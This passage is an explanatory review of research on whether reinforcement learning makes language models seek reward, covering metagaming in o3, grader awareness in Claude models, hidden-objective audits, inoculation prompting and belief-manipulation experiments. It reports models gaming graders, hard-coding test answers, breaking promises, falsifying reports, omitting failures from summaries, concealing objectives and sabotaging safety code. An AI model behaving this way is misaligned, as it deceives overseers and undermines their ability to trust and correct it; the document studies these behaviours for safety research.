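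The model's ability to tell real transcripts from tests when asked did not improve significantly during this period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that its inclination to consider whether a transcript was real or a test may have changed instead. That would fit the idea that pretraining supplies most of a model's information about graders, and that reinforcement learning rewards the model for using it.

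The model did not reliably misbehave more as it thought more about graders. In one scenario, it answers a survey in private and can then give a safety board a falsified copy. Over training, the model considered more possibilities for what the grader might reward in this scenario, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, also stayed very rare throughout this part of training.

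Later training, including alignment training, had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model started behaving well for better reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

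In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) objects to the concept of metagaming itself. A tabletop game has a rulebook that defines what is part of the game, but a prompt has none. Alice might write a task and think the model shouldn't consider how it will be graded. Bob might write the same words and want the model to think hard about what will count as a good job. The model has to work out which of these the author wants, and that reasoning would itself be metagaming by the study's definition.

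The problem appears in one published transcript, where the o3 version had to say whether a benchmark question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It reasoned at length about who would ask this and which dataset the question came from. Nostalgebraist found the wording so ambiguous that the only solution was to look up the original paper, which is roughly what the model tried to do from memory. Schoen replied in the comments that the example was meant to show how tangled the reasoning can get, and that the post should have made this clearer. Schoen considers other examples more typical, such as reasoning that expresses concern about a monitor the task never mentions, but agrees that the concept needs a better definition.

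The objection is a good reason not to treat metagaming as misbehavior, but it does less to weaken the evidence about models' beliefs. Nostalgebraist thinks that any capable model will infer where its prompt came from, and a model that was graded for much of its training can reasonably infer a grader. The exact percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on what the monitor counted as metagaming, and nostalgebraist could not find the monitor's instructions in the post.

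### Awareness that stays out of the text

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning in tasks that never mentioned grading. In one task, an early version of the model had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. It guessed that the grader's clock might be running behind and considered how to satisfy the grader, rather than asking the user about the date.

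Anthropic found these cases concerning because the model seemed to prioritize appearing to succeed over succeeding. It saw no clear examples in the finished model, which was also more honest than its predecessors in several tests. When asked to summarize a flawed coding session, Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. A model that reasoned about graders during training can therefore still be fairly candid about its mistakes.

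Anthropic also looked for grader awareness that the model didn't express in its text. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a network's activations into short verbal descriptions. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes and decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each. A classifier then flagged descriptions that were about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they found signs of grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader, though some of those prompts did mention grading.

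The 5% figure could be too low, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long episode. If signs of awareness appeared on 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss them 61% of the time. The figure could also be too high. If the tool and classifier together gave a false alarm on one token in a thousand, and one alarm was enough to flag an episode, about 4.9% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged even if the model never represented a grader. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate and doesn't trust it to give precise rates.

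Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, provides a better check by comparing two groups of coding environments. In one group, Anthropic had judged that a model could easily exploit the AI system grading it. In the other, the risk was low. Grader awareness was much more common in the high-risk group, and signs of exploitation appeared almost only there. False alarms spread evenly over all episodes would not produce this pattern.

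For their second method, the researchers compared the network's activations at the end of a sentence about an assistant writing code with those at the end of a similar sentence that added a grader. The difference gave them a direction that should correspond to being graded. Activations from the high-risk environments lay further along such directions. Within those environments, activations from the episodes that the first method had flagged also lay further along them. The researchers also tried to find grader awareness with a third tool, a sparse autoencoder, but failed.

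Awareness increased during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and most of it was a passive expectation of being graded. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes. All these measurements come from a version of the model somewhat different from the one Anthropic released.

As in the Othello experiments, the researchers edited the activations to test whether the model uses what it represents. When they suppressed the grader directions, the model less often flagged small decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, most when they suppressed the direction for exploiting an AI judge through style. The code itself changed little. So in these environments, something close to an idea of the grader helped produce habits that the grader rewarded.

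Nostalgebraist offers another reading of the experiment, in which the suppressed directions may represent a style that the model associates with gaming a foolish judge, rather than a belief that such a judge is present. The habits also look more like reflexes than a strategy. When users tell Fable that its displays of virtue annoy them, it can explain accurately why they don't work, but it has great trouble stopping. An assistant that was using its knowledge to please its reader would adapt. Experiments that give a model contrasting beliefs about its grader suggest that models do sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, and Nostalgebraist accepts this.

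Anthropic's results show that grader awareness is only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The model also showed little grader awareness in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use. If the habits persist in ordinary conversations where the model isn't thinking about a grader, they no longer depend on grader awareness, though it may have helped create them.

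### Acting on a description of the grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model beliefs about its grader directly. They made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model on synthetic documents that described these biases as research findings. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

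The model also exploited the five remaining biases, though its training had never rewarded it for doing so. This directly tests a question from the example of the thousand repairs. A system that had learned a list of 47 tricks, like the hypothesis with listed exceptions, would have no reason to use a forty-eighth, whereas one that had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly could exploit the other five biases using what it had read. The model had combined facts from separate parts of its training, much like the model that identified a city from scattered distances.

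The researchers also trained the model to conceal what it was doing and challenged four teams to find out. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. So asking a model may not be enough to find out what it believes about its grader.

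This experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can use a general description of its grader to choose actions that no one has rewarded. But the researchers wrote the description themselves and then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases it listed. Ordinary RLHF doesn't provide a description as explicit or training as targeted. The biases were also fictional, so the model relied on what it had read and hadn't discovered anything true about a real grader.

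### The same behavior, a different lesson

A model can also infer what rewarded behavior means. Suppose the coding assistant passes a test by hard-coding the expected answer, and training reinforces this. It might learn to cheat on tests, to do whatever its instructions ask, or to be the kind of assistant that cheats in general. Which of these it learns depends on the prompt.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B, a small language model, to imitate solutions to programming problems. Every solution hard-coded a value to pass the one test that the model could see. In some training runs, the researchers added an instruction that asked for this, such as a request for code that works only on the provided test. They then removed the instruction and gave the model new problems, with two hidden tests for each. Models trained with the instruction hard-coded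 less and solved more problems correctly than models trained without it. With two of the four instructions, the model even did better than it had before training.

The instruction has to fit the behavior, and irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to use C#, worked much worse. Similar methods reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

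Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied the same method in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They looked at models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to express hostility to people in unrelated conversations. The misalignment spread much less when the researchers told the model in the training prompts that it was a malicious, evil assistant. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

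Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt explains away the apparent malice. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assistant is a cheat by character. A cheat hard-codes an answer 90% of the time, whether or not anyone asks. An honest assistant does it 1% of the time unasked but 60% of the time when the instructions request it. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the assistant is a cheat after one hard-coded answer:

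- Unasked: 0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.01) ≈ 48%
- Asked: 0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

The method can work even if the network doesn't perform this calculation. In the same example, the hard-coded answer has a probability of about 2% when the prompt doesn't ask for it and 60% when it does. The training loss, −ln P, falls from about 4.0 nats without the request to 0.5 with it, so training has less to correct when the prompt already makes the answer likely. Tan and colleagues suggest that this reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere.

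Prior knowledge still matters on this account, because it determines which behavior a prompt makes likely. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

Both of those papers trained models on examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where such cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on unrelated tests. For instance, it cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. When the training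 prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment was 75% to 90% lower.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) repeats the basic comparison. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while models that cheated under one scored about the same as models that never cheated. The researchers then tried to produce the same protection by training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this view. It expressed the view much more often than before, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, and described its own hacks more favorably. But the training on these documents did not stop the misalignment from spreading.

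So what a model says about a reward can differ from what it learns from that reward. Marks and colleagues' model also got its beliefs from documents, but those beliefs did guide its behavior. This may be because later training rewarded the model for using them, while training may not have rewarded using a general opinion about hacking.

In the o3 study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no broad misalignment in their model, which is unsurprising given how rarely it succeeded at reward hacking in training. The discussion under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* raises another possible explanation. The model often seemed to persuade itself that its developers really wanted a misaligned action. If it had done so throughout training, its own reasoning would in effect have served as an inoculation prompt.

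### Does feedback have one true explanation?

Inoculation doesn't contradict the argument that a capable system will infer the rating process. That argument treats a score as evidence about its cause. Hard-coded answers score well because they pass the visible test, whatever the prompt says, and a system that predicts its scores accurately has to predict this. But the cause of a score doesn't determine what a system should do in a new situation, and in these experiments models learned different lessons from the same behavior.

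A defender of the argument could reply that the prompt is part of the evidence. Without an inoculation prompt, a hard-coded answer violates the task but passes the test, so rewarding it supports the explanation "pass the test" over "do what the instructions ask". With the prompt, the same answer does both, so the training data no longer favor the explanation that developers fear. Both fit equally well, as with the perfect rater. Wichers and colleagues describe their method similarly, saying that they change the instructions to match the oversight, while others try to improve the oversight to match the task.

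On this reading, feedback favors some explanations over others, but developers can change which ones by changing what they ask for. That counts against the strongest form of step 3 of the argument, in which a capable system that is rewarded for a rater's mistakes must come to pursue high ratings. It doesn't settle what a system would learn when raters mistakenly reward behavior that its prompts don't ask for or permit.

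The protection is also incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the prompt doesn't ask for it and had not appeared in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. The model may therefore still have learned some of the unwanted behavior, and show it in contexts that resemble training.

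Developers also need some idea of the flaw before they can ask for it, though a rough idea may be enough. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the training data contained a deliberately planted secret trigger, and a prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened it. For rater errors that nobody has noticed, developers might similarly ask the coding assistant for a repair that will look right to its reviewer, whether or not it works. Most of the repairs in its training would be genuine, but that may not be a serious problem. When Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompts on data without the unwanted behavior, performance on the tasks did not fall significantly, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

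## Does knowing how ratings are produced make high ratings the goal?

A coding assistant could understand its reviewers' blind spots perfectly and still write only repairs that work. The argument about ratings therefore depends on a further claim, that training turns a system's understanding of its scores into a goal of getting high ones. Tyre doubted this claim, and the two sides disagree most about it.

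Reward-seeking also differs from reward-hacking, and Meinke (2026) gives examples of each without the other in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simulated boat that spins in circles because this scores well is reward-hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A coding model might notice that it could hard-code a test answer, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and write a proper solution. It is then reward-seeking but not reward-hacking, since it does what its designers wanted.

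### The case from selection

Wentworth compares how much approval different goals would earn. Suppose an assistant faces 1,000 bugs. It can fix 950 of them, and for the other 50 it can only produce repairs that look right but fail. If it aims for working repairs, it reports that it couldn't fix those 50 and gets 950 approvals. If it aims for approval, it also submits the 50 failed repairs and gets 1,000. Aiming for approval earns at least as much on every bug, so training should favor that aim wherever the two aims lead to different behavior.

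Correcting the ratings may not change this. If raters learn to catch the 50 failures, an assistant that aims for approval stops submitting them and still scores as well as an honest one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the same point about reward-seeking in general. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding training cases where it leads to the wrong behavior. But a system that correctly anticipates its grader scores well on the new cases too, so training doesn't penalize its goal.

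### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks this argument misunderstands what reward does. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner describes reward as something that shapes a network, not something the network receives and learns to want. When an action scores well, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that produced it, and those computations needn't refer to reward.

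Turner gives the example of a robot that earns reward for putting away trash. Early in training, it might contain a computation like "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Reward strengthens and elaborates that computation, and the robot ends up with something like a drive to put away trash. Reward can only strengthen thoughts the robot actually has, so it would strengthen "putting away trash will lead to reward" only if the robot had that thought. Turner asks why we would expect this any more than we would expect a robot working in a blue room to think "putting away trash will lead to the wall being blue".

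A robot that later learns about reward still judges its plans by the values it already has. Suppose it finds a button that delivers a huge reward. If it predicts that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects the trash, it leaves the button alone because it cares about the trash. Similarly, a person can know that a drug would be extremely rewarding and avoid it for that reason. Turner argues only that we shouldn't expect reward to be the main thing that systems trained in this way care about, not that no system could ever value it.

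This is a good answer to the claim that reward is a system's goal by definition. It also shows a gap in Wentworth's comparison. An assistant that aims for approval may earn 50 more approvals, but training can't favor that aim unless it influences what the assistant tries.

However, unlike the trash robot, a language model has read about exams, inspections and reinforcement learning before it gets its first score. Thoughts about graders can therefore occur from the start of training, and in the o3 study they became more common as training went on. Such thoughts can also raise its score. Unlike the robot's thoughts about the color of the wall, which don't affect what it does, thoughts about the reviewer can change what the assistant submits on the 50 bugs it can't fix.

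The button example can also count against Turner's conclusion. Suppose an assistant cares about working repairs and knows that low scores will change what it cares about. It then has a reason to seek high scores, to protect its current values. While training lasted, it would act much as if high ratings were its final goal, though they would not be.

### Human concepts and early values

Zack Davis, a writer on alignment, argues that pretrained models reason with human concepts rather than about the rater. When a language model works on the 29 February bug, it reasons about leap years, date checks and crashes, because it learned from text in which programmers wrote about those things. Ratings then adjust a system that already has a fairly ordinary concept of a working repair.

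This limits what we can conclude from the thousand verdicts' 272 bits of evidence for L, the hypothesis that the rater approves whatever looks right. That evidence is relevant to a reward model, but the assistant only has to write repairs. It learns about the rater's mistakes through differences in score among the repairs it tries. If it never tries a convincing fake, the rater's tendency to approve fakes has no effect on it.

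Wentworth can accept nearly all of this. He already expects a capable system to have the human concepts, and his claim is about which of those concepts its plans will serve. Human text also describes many students who write what the examiner likes and employees who look busy when the boss walks past, so "please the reviewer" is one of those concepts. Davis's argument gives a reason to think that a pretrained model starts out far from pursuing ratings, but training on human feedback still pushes it toward them.

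Tyre also doubted that a later model of the rating process would replace values the assistant had learned earlier, while Wentworth expected a general system to reinterpret its early lessons. The arithmetic of training gives some support to Tyre's view. In the robot hand example, each training step was proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between the two behaviors, and that product was 0.125. Suppose our assistant already gets 95% approval by honest work and thinks about its reviewer's approval on one attempt in a thousand. If those attempts got 100% approval, the step would be proportional to 0.001 · 0.999 · 0.05, or about 0.00005, which is 2,500 times smaller than in the robot hand example.

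If a value learned early already leads to nearly the highest possible ratings, it is therefore hard for further training to replace. But small changes could still add up if training on thousands of different tasks always changed the model in the same direction.

### Which motivations can training select?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these forces. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as Turner's rule for grabbing trash. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces causes training to select it. How common a pattern becomes also depends on a prior, which covers everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as pretraining or a preference for simple computations. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms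 of Cognitive Patterns* that describing language models this way could suit alignment research better than its current vocabulary.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the selection process as a causal graph. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Reward affects which patterns gain influence, and so what the agent does after deployment. We can then place possible motivations on the graph and ask how well each would do under selection.

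A competent agent that wants reward gets as much of it as possible in training. So does a schemer, which wants something else in the long run and seeks reward to gain influence later. An agent with a patchwork of narrower drives can too, for example if it likes working code, passing tests and tidy explanations in just the right proportions. All three then behave the same in training, so we can't tell from selection alone which one we would get. That depends on the prior, meaning how likely each kind of agent is before we take selection into account.

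An agent could also succeed in training because it wants high reward, the training update that follows, or the influence it will have afterward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls all such agents fitness-seekers and says there is no special reason to expect the ones that want reward itself. The paper also says it is "far from certain" that any fitness-seekers will arise, partly because inoculation prompts can make well-behaved motivations score almost as well.

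This means the worry about the coding assistant doesn't depend on it literally wanting ratings. It also means Wentworth's comparison leaves open what the assistant aims for, because "aims for approval" is one of many descriptions that fit an assistant that gets 1,000 approvals out of 1,000.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns part of this into equations. Suppose we could sort every attempt at a task into those where the model reasons about its reward and those where it doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, S the average reward those attempts earn, and L the average reward of the rest. The letter L stands for "local skill", because it covers abilities that help in one kind of task, such as knowing how date checks work. The model's expected reward is

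R = p · S + (1 − p) · L

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, so we can write p = σ(z), S = σ(x) and L = σ(y), and let training adjust z, x and y. If training follows the slope of R, they change at these rates:

- dz/dt = α_z · p(1 − p)(S − L)
- dx/dt = α_x · p · S(1 − S)
- dy/dt = α_y · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

The constants α_z, α_x and α_y set how fast each quantity can change. In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than local skill does. In the other two, the model improves at each approach in proportion to how often it uses that approach. Both kinds of skill can eventually reach 1, so a model can in principle get a perfect score without ever reasoning about reward.

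Whether reasoning about reward takes over depends on whether it becomes common before local skill catches up. Suppose reasoning about reward earns 0.8 at the start and local skill earns 0.2, but only 1% of attempts involve such reasoning. Let α_z equal α_y, and keep S at 0.8 for simplicity, since almost all the practice goes to local skill while reward-seeking is rare. By the time L reaches 0.8 and the advantage is gone, p has risen only from 1% to 1.04%. This outcome is much like the one Turner described for his trash robot.

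Now suppose the model trains on N different kinds of task. Learning on one may carry over to the others. If every other task contributes a fraction c of what it would contribute to itself, then α in effect becomes

α · (1 + (N − 1) · c)

Reasoning about a grader might carry over very well between tasks, because "work out what the grader is checking for" applies to date bugs, essays and spreadsheets alike. Knowing how date checks work doesn't help with essays. In the extreme case, c is 1 for reward-seeking and 0 for local skill. Reward-seeking then grows N times as fast as before, while each local skill grows no faster. With the same starting numbers, about 26 kinds of task are enough for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before local skill catches up. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, it takes about 257 kinds of task.

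So a reward-seeking thought that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as much variety. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same pattern. When both quantities are on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line. The line also appears when learning carries over better between similar tasks than between dissimilar ones.

The effect of variety depends entirely on the assumption about what carries over between tasks. If local skill carried over as well as reward-seeking does, N would cancel out. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of careful debugging. A model trained on very varied tasks might become a very good general engineer and have little to gain from thinking about its grader.

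Another reader wanted the model to include the effort that thinking about a grader takes away from the task, because this effort should make such thinking disappear where it adds nothing. The equations also treat the two kinds of skill as unconnected, although an assistant that gets better at fixing bugs presumably gets better at pleasing reviewers too. *Physics of RL* notes that including this connection would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

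If the task is clear and the grader always judges it correctly, an assistant can't get more reward by thinking about the grader than by doing the task well, so S − L is unlikely to be positive once the assistant is competent. Mistaken approvals create an advantage that local skill can't remove, because some of the reward is only available for a repair that fools the grader. Vague instructions have a similar effect, since an assistant can then gain by guessing what the grader will check. But even a persistent advantage doesn't guarantee that an assistant reasons about reward, because it could instead learn a separate habit for each kind of grader mistake.

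### Starting points and variety

The first equation also shows why the starting point matters so much. Since p = σ(z), p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². While p is small, doubling it makes it grow about four times as fast. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies such "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which patterns that are already common when reinforcement learning begins pull further ahead. Geodesic therefore concentrates on the properties a model has after pretraining and a first round of imitation, just before heavy reinforcement learning. On this view, Davis's point about pretraining matters a great deal, because reward-seeking has little chance to grow in a model that starts with a strong habit of reasoning about the task.

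*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that reward can only act on the motivations a model tries out during training, so developers might influence the result by changing what it tries, even if they can't improve the grader. Inoculation prompts may work partly this way. If an assistant hard-codes an answer because the prompt asked for it, it is trying out obedience, so the reward strengthens obedience.

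These arguments are theoretical, and the toy model's assumptions are hard to check in a real training run. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to make such quantities measurable. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, designed it to quantify the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

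The toy model helps explain why this could hold even when the total amount of training stays fixed. If we divide the same training evenly among N tasks, each local skill gets only 1/N of the practice. A way of thinking that carries over completely gets practice from every task, so it loses none. Developers of general assistants want variety because it makes their products more useful, so they can't easily give it up to avoid this effect.

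### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether real models seek reward, we need cases where the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want another. Simply describing such a conflict in a prompt doesn't work well. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models often recognize that they are being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

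They instead changed the models' beliefs through further training on synthetic documents, the technique that Marks and colleagues used to teach a model about made-up biases. The documents looked like news articles, style guides or meeting transcripts. They described what each party prefers but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't copy the behavior. Each set contained about 4,600 documents.

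Most of the preferences concerned three matters of programming style with no right answer:

- building a list in one compact expression (a comprehension) or with a loop;
- using single or double quotation marks;
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping at once when something goes wrong.

The documents attributed these preferences to an automatic grader at OpenAI, to users, to OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, to invented European Union laws.

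One set of beliefs isn't enough for a clear result. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of inference belief transfer, and it happened in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favors comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

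Their solution was to train two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit(r₁) − logit(r₂), where logit(r) = ln(r / (1 − r))

A positive Δ means the model leans toward the grader's preference, a negative Δ means it leans toward users' preference, and zero means it favors neither. The logarithm makes rare and common habits comparable. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by more than five and the second by less than 1.2. If a copy always or never used comprehensions, the logit would be infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary program with comprehensions and one without before calculating the shares.

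To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for every version. In the version trained to please graders, for example, the share of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader instead. The original model had also favored the grader, and the researchers think this version learned what it was trained to do less thoroughly than the others.

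### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training that the metagaming study examined, again before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover every pair of parties, every style preference and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, later versions sided with the grader against each of users, the leadership and EU law more than earlier versions did. The results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership. This makes it harder to argue that later versions simply absorb documents better, since that should have affected every pair. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about a promise, but smaller and less consistent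 on two other sets.

A model might reasonably think that nobody cares much about quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues ran a version of the experiment about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

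| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the beliefs about doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

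The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so those documents didn't make it less honest. In that condition it had also read that the company's leadership demands honesty, which made little difference. Its behavior did change when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version became more honest in both conditions, perhaps because so much of the text was about keeping promises.

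This is more informative for the dispute about goals than a count of thoughts about graders, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work. Here the researchers changed the model's belief, and its behavior changed as a result. The results fit badly with the view that reward only builds habits that don't refer to reward. They are still compatible with Turner's account of how training works, since "find out what the grader wants, then do it" is itself a habit that reward could have strengthened.

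### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more models that it had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and they had learned to do this by editing the test files. If they had learned only this trick, their beliefs about a grader's taste in programming style should have made no difference.

But the difference was large in gpt-oss-120b. Learning what the grader prefers shifted the cheating version's use of comprehensions by an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. These results are consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that the gpt-oss model picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

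Like the model that read about made-up biases, the gpt-oss model seems to have learned more than a set of specific tricks. Reinforcement learning had rewarded it for one kind of cheating, but it also became more responsive to graders on matters unrelated to cheating.

### How far the results reach

The o3 findings come from one training run of one model family, and these versions were never used as products. OpenAI's later safety training might have reduced the tendency or taught the model what safety graders like. The tasks were mostly short and covered three points of style and one conflict over honesty.

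The method has its own weaknesses. Further training on millions of words may change more than a model's beliefs, and the documents about one party may be more convincing than those about another. The second problem could distort the size of a gap but is less likely to explain why the gap grew during training. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, because models working on a task often failed to recall what they had learned. The method could therefore miss a real effect in a new model.

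That makes a recent failed replication hard to interpret. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment as a course project and did not find the effect. The project used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic grading. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce the effect, as we would expect from the toy model, or perhaps the documents didn't work as well on this model. At least, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce measurable reward-seeking every time.

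These experiments also differ from the original worry about human raters. The grader was automatic, and, as in the experiment with made-up biases, the models read about its preferences and didn't have to infer them from scores. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, which applies whether high scores are a model's final goal or a means to another goal. So their results support the claim that training can make a system act on what it believes its grader rewards, but they don't establish that high ratings become its final goal or that it would seize control of them.

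### Can training instill more than pleasing the grader?

If reinforcement learning pushes models toward their graders, other kinds of training might push them elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehavior when facing fictional dilemmas of its own fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

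Advising someone else is different from resisting temptation yourself, so the model can't have done well just by remembering which answers had been right. Training on documents and stories also involves no grader, at least when the model learns by predicting text. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that training can teach a capable system only what its trainers reward.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. It then scored better on the test, but did no better on separate audits of its behavior. We would expect this if the model had learned what that kind of test checks for, but also if it had picked up a narrow habit without any idea of a grader. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

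OpenAI has had some success with reinforcement learning itself, rewarding a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, education, law and other subjects. The model then scored higher on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks than a comparison model with the same amount of training. Broad improvement is encouraging, but a reward-seeker that had learned to recognize tests of good character could also improve on most of these benchmarks.

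Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, is cautious about such results. Jack Lindsey writes in its *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model can fail to apply a good value in a new setting without caring about its score, so poor generalization isn't the same as reward-seeking. But it weakens the hope that values learned early will hold up under later pressure, because if a value covers only a few situations, whatever else training has strengthened will determine how the model behaves in the others.

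## How much harm do systematic rating errors do when a system optimizes hard?

If a system does end up pursuing high ratings, the result could be slightly worse repairs or a disaster. Davis gives a good reason to doubt that it would be a disaster. Image classifiers can learn well from data in which most labels are wrong, so Davis asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make an AI perform a little worse.

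There is strong evidence that neural networks can tolerate label errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. About 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance, yet the network still recognized more than 90% of new digits. In another test, they made the errors favor particular wrong digits, with 20 bad labels for each good one. Performance held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

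### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

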